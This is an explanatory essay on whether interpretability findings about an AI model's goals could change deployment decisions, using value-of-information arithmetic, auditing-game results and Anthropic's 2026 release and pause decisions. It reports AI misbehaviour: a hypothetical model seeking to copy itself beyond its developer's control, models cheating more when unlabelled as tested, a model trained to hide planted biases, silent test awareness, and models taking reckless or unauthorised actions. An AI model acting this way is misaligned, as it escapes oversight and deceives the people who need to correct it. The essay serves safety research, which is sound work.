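# When knowing an AI model's goals is not enough to stop it

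## Reading a model's goals and being able to act on them

Interpretability research examines a model's internals to explain what the model represents and computes. Researchers hope to learn a model's goals this way, among other things. A goal here is an outcome that a model's behaviour consistently works towards across situations, whether or not the model states it. A dangerous goal is one whose pursuit would cause serious harm if the model had the means and the opportunity. Learning that a model has a dangerous goal does not stop the model, because someone still has to act on the finding. Their options depend on circumstances that interpretability does not affect, such as who holds copies of the model and who relies on it.

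A company that knows its model's goals may still not know what it can do about them. Suppose a company's model writes software, answers customers and keeps records for several million people. The interpretability team proves that the model is working towards placing copies of itself on computers outside the company's control. The model has not yet had a good opportunity to do this, and users have noticed nothing. The company could try to train the goal away, but it would then have to check that this had worked. It could take the model offline, but several hospitals would lose the system that runs their appointments. A competitor also sells a similar model and may never have looked inside it. The company itself has published a smaller version, which may share the goal and which thousands of strangers have downloaded.

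### Weights, evidence and the four levers

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a fairly standard program uses to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer starts from random weights, runs the model on huge quantities of text and tasks, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have given a better score. Any goals the model ends up with are by-products of these many small adjustments, not something anyone wrote into the weights, so even its developer has to discover them afterwards. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows.

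The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and gives users access over a network, so it can change what every user gets at once. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes two products built on one underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, a less capable model answers queries on some sensitive topics. Mythos 5, which is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, lifts some of those safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. It has no central way to change what users get, because each person with a copy decides how to run it.

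Four actions can still change what a model does or whether it runs, and "lever" is a convenient word for them:

- Withholding is a decision not to release a model, or not to use it inside the company.
- Retraining is further training, or training again from an earlier point, meant to change a model's goals.
- Withdrawal is a developer's own decision to take a released model out of use.
- Shutdown means stopping the running copies of a model, whether its developer or someone else does it.

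The commentary *Claude Mythos* recounts that Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. It is too late for the imaginary company to do this with its current model, so it can only withhold the next one.

A developer deciding whether to pull any of these levers can draw on two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs and actions, including any reasoning it writes out before answering, and internal evidence comes from examining the inside of the model. Behavioural evidence is easier to collect, but it becomes unreliable when a model behaves differently under test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative measurements of this problem. In a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026,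 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A developer who saw only the labelled runs would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the label.

### How far goal-reading has come

A language model processes text as a series of words and word fragments, called tokens. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations carry the information the model is working with, but people can't interpret the raw numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into English.

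A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes one activation in place of an input word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, learns to rebuild the original activation from that description alone. Both networks are scored by the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which gives it a higher reward when its description allows a closer reconstruction. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions for training, which is useful because nobody knows what they are.

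Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the rebuilding error to the error of always guessing the average activation. A score of zero is no better than that constant guess, and a score of one is perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being readable, or even being about the activation's content. The descriptions are readable because the autoencoders were first trained on summaries that another Claude model wrote, and were penalized for drifting too far from that style. The descriptions also contain false details. For example, one autoencoder's description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that did not appear in the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring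 tokens were more often true.

Activation oracles are another way to turn a model's activations into readable text. An oracle is a language model that receives activations from a target model together with a plain-language question, such as what secret word the target is hiding. Its developers train it on questions whose answers they already know. Anthropic reported that oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks, though they had not been trained on activations from the altered models they were examining. An oracle answers only the questions it is given, so auditors can miss what they don't think to ask about. It may also report its own inferences as the target's. For example, if the target has registered several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, the oracle may make that inference and attribute it to the target. *Building Better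 Activation Oracles* (2026), a later assessment, recommends oracles mainly for complex, open-ended questions about activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such tools can find a deliberately hidden goal. They used an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a secret motivation and an auditor tries to uncover it. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research, trained in two stages. First it learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. These habits all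 came from a single motivation, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target and, depending on the condition, read the target's activations or search its training data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the target's internals or training linked its odd habits to known errors in reward models, not just list the habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

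The gain is large in relative terms, and earlier successes on this target had depended on finding the incriminating training data. Still, at least 85% of the runs failed, even though the auditor knew from its instructions that there was a misalignment to explain. The result also depended on where the researchers looked. Autoencoders for a later layer of the same model yielded descriptions of individual habits, with no mention of reward models. When auditors could search the documents from the first training stage, plain searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

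Other planted goals have been easier to find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with three hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two open-weight models. The researchers found internal features whose most typical contexts explicitly named the objective. Suppressing those features reduced the planted behaviour from its full rate to zero. However, the models' answers to the audit prompts openly revealed these objectives, so the experiment only partly resembles the search for a well-concealed goal.

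### Tests that the model recognises

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that Claude models sometimes believed they were in a test without saying so, a belief nobody had planted. In one safety exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail the engineer. In the transcript the researchers examined, its written reasoning contained no suspicion about the scenario, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

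To measure how common this was, the researchers drew 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. Anthropic reported a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for a standard programming benchmark, against less than 1% for the real conversations it sampled. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a different procedure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the Mythos figures and objects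 that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs that estimate more than the 43% figure.

The word "belief" is open to dispute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their reading with three checks: the measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use, it tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, and it moved as expected when they artificially strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being under test. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a state which only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass all three. They argue more broadly that accurately rebuilding an activation from a description proves only that the description contains enough information to identify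 the activation, and that the description can still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

Later experiments give this argument some support. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) fed the method activations from several layers and earlier positions and briefly rewarded true claims, which raised most of their measures. But with longer training, the descriptions became worse at revealing a model's silent mathematical reasoning, even as the rebuilding score kept improving. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that neither autoencoders nor an activation oracle turned information about a hint into text that a monitor could use, though a simple linear classifier could find that information in the same activations.

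*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward result for goal-reading. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted and edited the prompts to see which edits changed the behaviour. They then asked AI predictors to forecast the effect of each edit. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks an activation into a small number of recurring components. None of the three tools improved the forecasts. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This matters for goal-reading because a goal is a pattern across situations,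 so knowing a model's goal means being able to predict what it would do if the situation changed, and the predictors had a similar task. The experiment used fairly small open-weight models and mostly everyday conversations, and strong, persistent goals may well be easier to read than passing quirks. Even so, these results are far from the certainty that the imaginary company has about its model's goals.

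### Supposing complete knowledge

Assuming complete understanding of a model's goals separates failures of knowledge from failures of action, which real cases tend to mix. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware, during those actions, that they were transgressive. Anthropic released the model, and an outsider cannot tell whether stronger evidence would have changed that decision, or whether the company judged the behaviour tolerable and the alternatives worse. If knowledge is assumed to be complete, any harm that follows must come from having no working way to intervene or from choosing not to use one. The assumption also gives a way to rank research, since a finding has practical value only if it could change a decision that someone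 is still able to make. Decision theorists call this the finding's value of information.

Knowing a model's goals can help a little in acting on them. The dessert brand experiment used a discovery about internal features directly to suppress a behaviour, and convincing internal evidence might persuade a government to intervene when suspicion would not. Both routes still need someone with access to the running model or authority over those who have it.

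A team that knows everything about a model's dangerous goal can still fail to stop the model. If a developer withholds its model, a rival may release another with the same goal, and a developer that expects this may decide that holding back would achieve nothing. A model is also hard to withdraw once hospitals, banks or public offices have built their work around it, because switching it off causes harm of its own, and the people who would bear that harm will resist.

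Speed matters because every way of intervening takes time. The response time runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment the model has stopped. If the model can finish a harmful action in that time, the people in charge will be left to deal with the consequences. The last situation is when a model's weights have been released. The developer can retrain its own copy and stop every machine it owns, but the copies other people have downloaded keep the old goal and run for as long as their holders choose.

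## Working out whether a finding could change the decision

*Information Value Theory* (1966), by the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard, set out decision theory's standard method for calculating the value of information. The method compares the best result a person can expect if they learn a fact before choosing with the best they can expect if they don't.

Interpretability researchers have begun to apply a similar standard to their own field. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible. They define an action as a decision that people make in response to a finding and would not have made otherwise. By this definition, proof that a model has a dangerous goal leads to no action if the company releases the model anyway or had already decided to withhold it. Howard's calculation also puts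 a number on how much a change of decision is worth.

### The formula

Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, describes a decision problem with four ingredients. There is a set of available actions, a, and a set of possible states of the world, s. Each state has a probability, P(s), which is the decision-maker's estimate before any investigation. Each pairing of an action with a state has a utility, U(a, s), which is a number that is higher the better the result. The value of learning the true state before choosing is

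value = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Here Σₛ means "add up over all the states", and maxₐ means "take the highest figure that any available action gives".

The second half of the formula describes a choice made without knowing the state. The decision-maker calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying its utility in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. In the first half, the decision-maker learns the state before choosing, so they can pick the best action for each state. The probabilities still appear because nobody knows in advance which state the investigation will reveal.

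The value of learning the state is never negative, because a person who learns it can still do what they would have done otherwise. The value is zero when the same action is best in every state. If utility is measured in money, the value is also the highest price worth paying for the information.

A finding can remove a lot of uncertainty without helping anyone make a decision. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, a paper on military analysis, Washburn imagines a commander deciding whether to fire at a tank. It is probably an enemy tank, but there is a 10% chance that it is friendly. Its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. By the usual measure of information, learning whether the number is odd removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while learning whose tank it is removes only 0.469 bits. Yet only the second fact helps the commander decide whether to fire. Similarly, a full account of how a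 model stores historical dates might be a greater scientific achievement than a yes-or-no answer about one goal, and still have no bearing on whether to release the model.

Washburn adds that the decision-maker must have the power to use the information. In the formula, this power is represented by the list of actions over which the maximum is taken. One of Washburn's examples is a study of air-force planning in which the best plan scored 119.4 without a weather forecast and 139.7 with one. The forecast was worth 20.3 because the planners could switch plans when the forecast changed. With only one plan available, it would have been worth nothing, however accurate it was.

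### A worked example

The imaginary company has not yet released its next model, so it can still choose whether to deploy it. It estimates a 0.1 chance that the model has a dangerous goal. All the figures are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Deploying the model brings in 10 if it is safe and costs 200 if it is dangerous, counting the harm to everyone. Withholding it brings in nothing and costs nothing.

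The company can also retrain the model and then deploy it. Retraining reduces the payoff by 2 and removes a dangerous goal with probability 0.8, but the company cannot tell whether it has worked. If the model was already safe, the payoff is 10 − 2 = 8. If it was dangerous, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−200) − 2 = −34, because there is a one in five chance that the company deploys a model that still has the goal.

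| Action | Model is safe (0.9) | Model is dangerous (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy as it is | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain, then deploy | 8 | −34 | 3.8 |

The last column is the weighted average of the two before it. For retraining, this is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−34) = 3.8. That is the highest average of the three options, so a company that knows nothing more should retrain the model and deploy it.

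Now suppose the interpretability team can tell the company for certain whether the model has a dangerous goal. The company would deploy a safe model without retraining it and withhold a dangerous one. Before hearing the answer, it can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the answer is worth 9 − 3.8 = 5.2. Of this, 1.8 comes from not retraining safe models, which saves 2 with probability 0.9. The other 3.4 comes from withholding dangerous models that the company would otherwise have retrained and released, which avoids a loss of 34 with probability 0.1.

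The same answer has a different value when the company has fewer options:

| Available actions | Best without knowing | Best with perfect knowledge | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, withhold or retrain | 3.8 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Deploy or withhold | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Deploy or retrain | 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Deploy only | −11 | −11 | 0 |

A company that cannot retrain the model would withhold it without further information, for a utility of 0. With perfect knowledge, it would release only safe models and expect a utility of 9. A company that can retrain but cannot withhold, perhaps because it has signed a contract to supply the model, gains only 1.8 from perfect knowledge. It can avoid retraining safe models, but it still retrains and deploys the dangerous ones, as it would have without that knowledge. A company that must deploy the model unchanged expects to lose 11 whether or not it knows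 the model is safe.

The result also depends on whose losses go into the table. Suppose the company would bear only 20 of the 200 and ignores the rest. For the company, retraining and deploying a dangerous model now yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) − 2 = 2, which is better than the 0 it gets from withholding, so it would retrain and deploy a model it knew was dangerous. Perfect knowledge is still worth 1.8 to the company, but all of that comes from saved retraining costs, and the public is no safer.

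### Why losing an option can make knowledge worth more

In the second row of the table, removing the option of retraining raises the value of perfect knowledge from 5.2 to 9, because a company that knows nothing does worse without that option. Retraining is a hedge, useful mainly when the company does not know what it is dealing with. A company with perfect knowledge never retrains in this example, because it deploys safe models and withholds dangerous ones, so its expected result stays at 9. The company that knows nothing relied on retraining, and its expected result falls from 3.8 to 0.

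Losing an option never improves the outcome, because the best action on a short list cannot be better than the best on a longer list that contains all the same actions. This holds in each state and on average across states, so removing an action cannot raise either half of the formula. The value of information rises when the second half falls further than the first. A high value of information can therefore mean that the decision-maker is in a weak position. It is a good guide to what an investigation is worth given a company's options, but not to which options the company should want.

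According to *The Determinants of Information Value*, features of the decision setting do not consistently raise or lower the value of information. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asks which changes to the available actions make every possible piece of evidence at least as valuable as before, whatever the decision-maker believed at the start. Removing an action that is sometimes the best choice never does this if another such action remains. So the rise from 5.2 to 9 cannot hold for every test and every starting belief.

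Whitmeyer's example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained or broken. At first the doctor can only put the hand in a cast or do nothing. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, even slight evidence helps the doctor choose. An insurer then agrees to cover a cautious treatment of stretching and exercises, which is the best choice when the doctor is unsure. Slight evidence is now worthless, because the doctor will prescribe the exercises with or without it. Surgery, by contrast, is the best choice only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, so covering it replaces just one of the existing options, and only for some beliefs. Whitmeyer proves that adding a single action makes information more valuable in all cases if and only if the action replaces just one existing option in this way.

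The same method works for the company's options. With all three available, it should deploy the model as it is if the chance of a dangerous goal is below about 1.2%, retrain it if the chance is between 1.2% and 19%, and withhold it above that. Without retraining, it would switch from deploying to withholding at 4.8%. Retraining therefore replaces deployment between 1.2% and 4.8% and withholding between 4.8% and 19%, much like the exercises. Adding withholding to the other two options replaces only retraining, as surgery replaces only the cast. So with these payoffs, being able to withhold a model can only add to the value of studying it, while being able to retrain it makes some findings more valuable and others less.

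### A test that misses most dangerous models

A more realistic test might catch 15% of dangerous models, close to the auditors' best success rate with natural language autoencoders alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the test never raises a false alarm.

Imagine 1,000 models like the company's, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The test raises an alarm for 15 of the dangerous ones. The other 985 models pass, and 85 of them are dangerous. A model that passes therefore has an 85 in 985 chance, or about 8.6%, of being dangerous, which is not much lower than the 10% the company started with.

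If the company can only deploy or withhold, it will withhold any model that sets off the alarm. For a model that passes, deploying has an expected utility of (900 × 10 − 85 × 200) / 985, or about −8.1, so the company will withhold that model too. It would also have withheld the model without any test, so the test is worth 0, even though the alarm is always right when it sounds.

With all three options, the company retrains and deploys a model that passes, for an expected utility of (900 × 8 − 85 × 34) / 985, or about 4.38. If the alarm sounds, retraining would yield −34, so the company withholds the model and gets 0. The expected utility with the test is 0.985 × 4.38 + 0.015 × 0 = 4.31, compared with 3.8 without it, so the test is worth 0.51. Multiplying 0.015 by 34 gives the same figure more quickly, because the test changes the decision only when the alarm sounds, which happens with probability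 0.015 and avoids a loss of 34.

So losing the option of retraining raises the value of perfect knowledge from 5.2 to 9 but lowers the value of this weak test from 0.51 to 0. Whitmeyer's result implies that some reversal of this kind must exist.

For the company with all three options, each extra percentage point of dangerous models caught adds 0.034 to the value of the test, so a test that caught half of them would be worth 1.7. The company that can only deploy or withhold gains nothing unless the test catches more than 55%. Above that rate, a pass brings the chance of danger below 4.8%, which makes deploying the better choice. Interpretability research could therefore raise the test's detection rate from 15% to 50% without changing any of that company's release decisions.

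False alarms quickly reduce the test's value. If the test also raised an alarm for 5% of safe models, the company with all three options would withhold 45 safe models in every 1,000 and lose the 8 it would have made on each. The test would then be worth only 0.15. At a false-alarm rate of just over 7%, it would be worth nothing, because an alarm would no longer be strong enough evidence to justify withholding the model. A developer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate to decide whether to use a test.

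### Testing for a disease that has no cure

Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to look for a disease in people who have no symptoms. In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten criteria for such screening programmes, drawn up by Wilson and Jungner. Two of the criteria are that the disease should have an accepted treatment and that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat the condition was perhaps the most important criterion. They pointed to lung cancer, where at least one survey had found that patients diagnosed before they reported symptoms survived little longer than the rest. They also warned that telling people about a condition can harm them if early treatment has not been shown to help.

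Testing for Huntington's disease seems to fail this criterion completely. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that gradually damages movement, thought and behaviour, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show whether a healthy adult carries the mutation, but no approved treatment slows the disease. The clinical primer *Huntington's disease* reports that under 20% of people at risk ask for the test, mainly because there is no such treatment.

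The people who do ask for the test often have other decisions in mind. *1993–2014* (Mandich, Lamp and colleagues, 2017) analysed two decades of testing at the University of Genoa, where 120 applicants answered a questionnaire about their reasons. Of these, 48% gave informing their children as a reason, 43% planning the future, and 42% family planning. Ten applicants who had dropped out came back between two and nine years later, mostly because they wanted to know their status before planning a pregnancy. The test offered no more information than before, but they now had a decision that depended on the result.

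The evidence is less clear on how often the result changes what people do. In Genoa, 74% of the respondents said they would ask for prenatal testing if they turned out to carry the mutation, but only 11 of the confirmed carriers, or 17%, returned to the clinic for it. By contrast, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington’s Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* describes an earlier study in which more than half of the carriers chose to have children with the help of prenatal or embryo testing, and about a third decided against having any more. Neither set of figures shows what the same people would have done without a test result, which the formula requires for comparison.

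The most common reason in Genoa, given by 65% of respondents, was simply the need to know. Meeting that need is a real benefit even if it changes no decision, but the formula counts it only if the utilities include relief from uncertainty. Washburn remarks that people will seek out information, and even pay for it, when they have no way to use it. Knowledge could also do harm in itself. A third of the Genoa respondents gave the difficulty of accepting a bad result as a reason against testing. The formula leaves out this harm because it assumes that learning the state does not change how good each outcome is.

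Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory interpretability research can be worth doing before anyone has a use for it, since later researchers may build on it. That is a good reason to fund such work, but it doesn't justify telling a company that it is safer today.

The available actions can also change even if the test doesn't. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide by 1 May 2027 on a gene therapy that could become the first approved treatment to slow Huntington's disease. Approval is uncertain, partly because the main comparison was with similar patients from an observational study rather than a placebo group. If the agency approves it, a positive test result could lead some carriers to a treatment they cannot get today.

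### Looking beyond the obvious remedy

A Huntington's test can be useful even though the disease has no cure, because the result may help an applicant decide whether to have a child. It is easy to overlook such other decisions with AI models too. The value of 0 in the "deploy only" row is correct only if none of the company's other decisions depend on the model's goals.

A company that cannot avoid deploying its model might still be able to limit which outside computers the model can reach. This could reduce the damage, though it is not one of the four levers because the model keeps its goal and continues to run. Suppose the restriction costs 6 in lost business and cuts the harm from a dangerous model from 200 to 150. A safe model then yields 4 and a dangerous one −156. If the company doesn't know which kind of model it has, the restriction has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−156)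 = −12. This is slightly worse than the −11 from deploying freely, so the company would not impose it. With perfect knowledge, the company would restrict only dangerous models and expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−156) = −6.6. Knowing the model's goals is now worth 4.4, although the company still expects to lose money and the public remains exposed to most of the danger.

An action belongs in this calculation only if the finding would affect whether someone takes it. If the restriction had almost no drawbacks, the company should apply it to every model, and learning about the goal would add very little. The action must also still be possible when the finding arrives.

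The person who can act on a finding may not work for the developer. Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers say who could use their findings, such as engineers who deploy models, professionals who rely on them, and policymakers. A hospital that learns of the model's goal could keep a backup appointment system ready, even if the company that made the model has no choice left.

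## Withholding a model when rivals will not wait

Withholding a model looks like the easiest way to stop it, because customers don't yet depend on it and no copies have left the company. An interpretability team may know that the next model has a dangerous goal, but executives and directors usually decide whether to release it. Before they withhold it, they have to believe the team's finding and also believe that holding the model back will do some good when other companies are about to release their own.

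### Convincing the people who decide

In the 2025 essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that evidence from a model's internals alone will rarely convince AI companies. The essay begins with a common plan for dealing with a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developer intended. Someone catches the model doing something outrageous, turns the incident into evidence that others can follow, and persuades the company to spend much more on safety or to stop using the model. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, seems to offer evidence before the model has done anything wrong, or when its actions are too subtle for people to recognise as harmful.

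Greenblatt considers a generous case in which researchers have trained a tool to give honest answers about a model's actions, with strong support from both theory and experiment. The tool indicates that one proposed action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People study the action and listen to an explanation, but still can't see how it would cause harm. Greenblatt doubts that the people in charge would make a large sacrifice on that basis. He also doubts that they would do so because of decoded deceptive reasoning, or because a deception detector fires more often when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. He thinks they will take drastic action only if the evidence rests at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and even solid behavioural evidence may not be enough.

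Greenblatt supports this forecast about people with thought experiments rather than real cases. Judging by the invented figures from the previous section, the strength of the evidence is only part of the difficulty. The company in that example starts with a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. With all three options open, it should withhold the model once that chance passes 19%. Evidence slightly more than twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one would be enough. But if the company ignored most of the harm to others, as in the earlier variant, even conclusive proof of a dangerous goal would not lead it to withhold the model.

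Greenblatt does see uses for internal evidence. It can lead researchers to behavioural evidence, such as an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. They would also need to show that they hadn't searched too hard, since a determined enough search might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also help people decide whether a known incident, such as a model sabotaging safety research, was a blunder or part of a plan. Greenblatt expects such evidence to carry modest weight, and more if the malign reasoning it reveals also predicts the model's behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools failed to improve forecasts of behaviour.

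Even if only a few employees trust the evidence, they could monitor a suspect model more closely, provided that this didn't make the model much less useful. A company could also commit in advance, perhaps through a binding contract, to respond in a set way if an internal test finds a dangerous goal. Greenblatt compares such a contract to a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Those who expect the test to find nothing would expect to give up little by signing, and nobody would have to win the argument later as a launch date approaches.

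### What Anthropic released and what it held back

The release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 gives a partial test of Greenblatt's argument. Anthropic released the model even though its *System Card* (2026) for the two products disclosed that the model seemed aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. People had already seen the behaviour, and the internal evidence helped to interpret it. Overstepping knowingly is more worrying than overstepping by mistake, which better information may correct.

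One of the company's reasons was that it judged the overall risk from misalignment to be low, though it acknowledged that general release created new ways for harm to arise. In behavioural tests, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview, and better than all other earlier Claude models. The reckless actions also served goals that users had set, and a model that cuts corners to finish someone's task does not necessarily have a dangerous goal of its own.

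Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, argues separately about misalignment the company knows of and misalignment it may have missed. Anthropic expects little harm from the known kind, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It considers undetected severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but is less sure it could contain it, and calls catastrophic harm from this source only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. On this reasoning, discovering a problem does not by itself count against release, because the company still has to ask how much harm to expect. Anthropic's leaders may therefore have fully believed the internal evidence and still released the model.

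Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release earlier in 2026 because of what the model could do, not because of its goals. The commentary *Claude Mythos* gives the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities as the reason, and the later system card fits that account. Mythos Preview did slightly better in Anthropic's behavioural tests than the model behind Fable 5, which the company released to everyone, so concern about goals would hardly explain withholding only Mythos Preview. The protection against misuse had changed. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are programs that divert sensitive requests to a less capable model. With these in place, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while the unprotected model scored far higher. The classifiers restrict what users can get from the model, but they aren't designed to make it less reckless.

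It is also easier to convince outsiders that a model has a dangerous capability than that it has a dangerous goal. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can check the flaw without trusting anyone's interpretation of the model's internals.

Visible behaviour also prompted a pause in training that Anthropic revealed in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. One other leading developer had already disclosed such a pause.

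Anthropic announced a further delay on 30 November, this time without such a trigger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to make the model's weights harder to steal and improve its alignment. He called the decision proactive (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company may extend the delay if it is unsatisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

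So a developer can slow down without a public scandal to force it. But the decision concerned a model that Anthropic had not yet trained, so a finding about the finished model's goals cannot have prompted it. The company also had new products, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced only three weeks earlier. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the decision was announced. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected a six-week delay to do the company much harm.

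### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

In 2023, Anthropic committed in advance to how it would respond to dangerous capabilities, though not to dangerous goals. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

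The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take whatever others do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company says of the more demanding steps, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what it will do in three situations involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

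| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' efforts to reduce risk, and to delay until it does |
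| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. This leaves the decision to the company's leaders, who would have to be persuaded at the time.

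Anthropic recommends in its policy that, once AI can automate AI research, developers argue strongly that their models have not acquired dangerous goals, "or are otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". A developer that had found a dangerous goal could therefore still meet the recommendation by arguing that its monitoring would contain the model.

Even a commitment based on capabilities can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold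 of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

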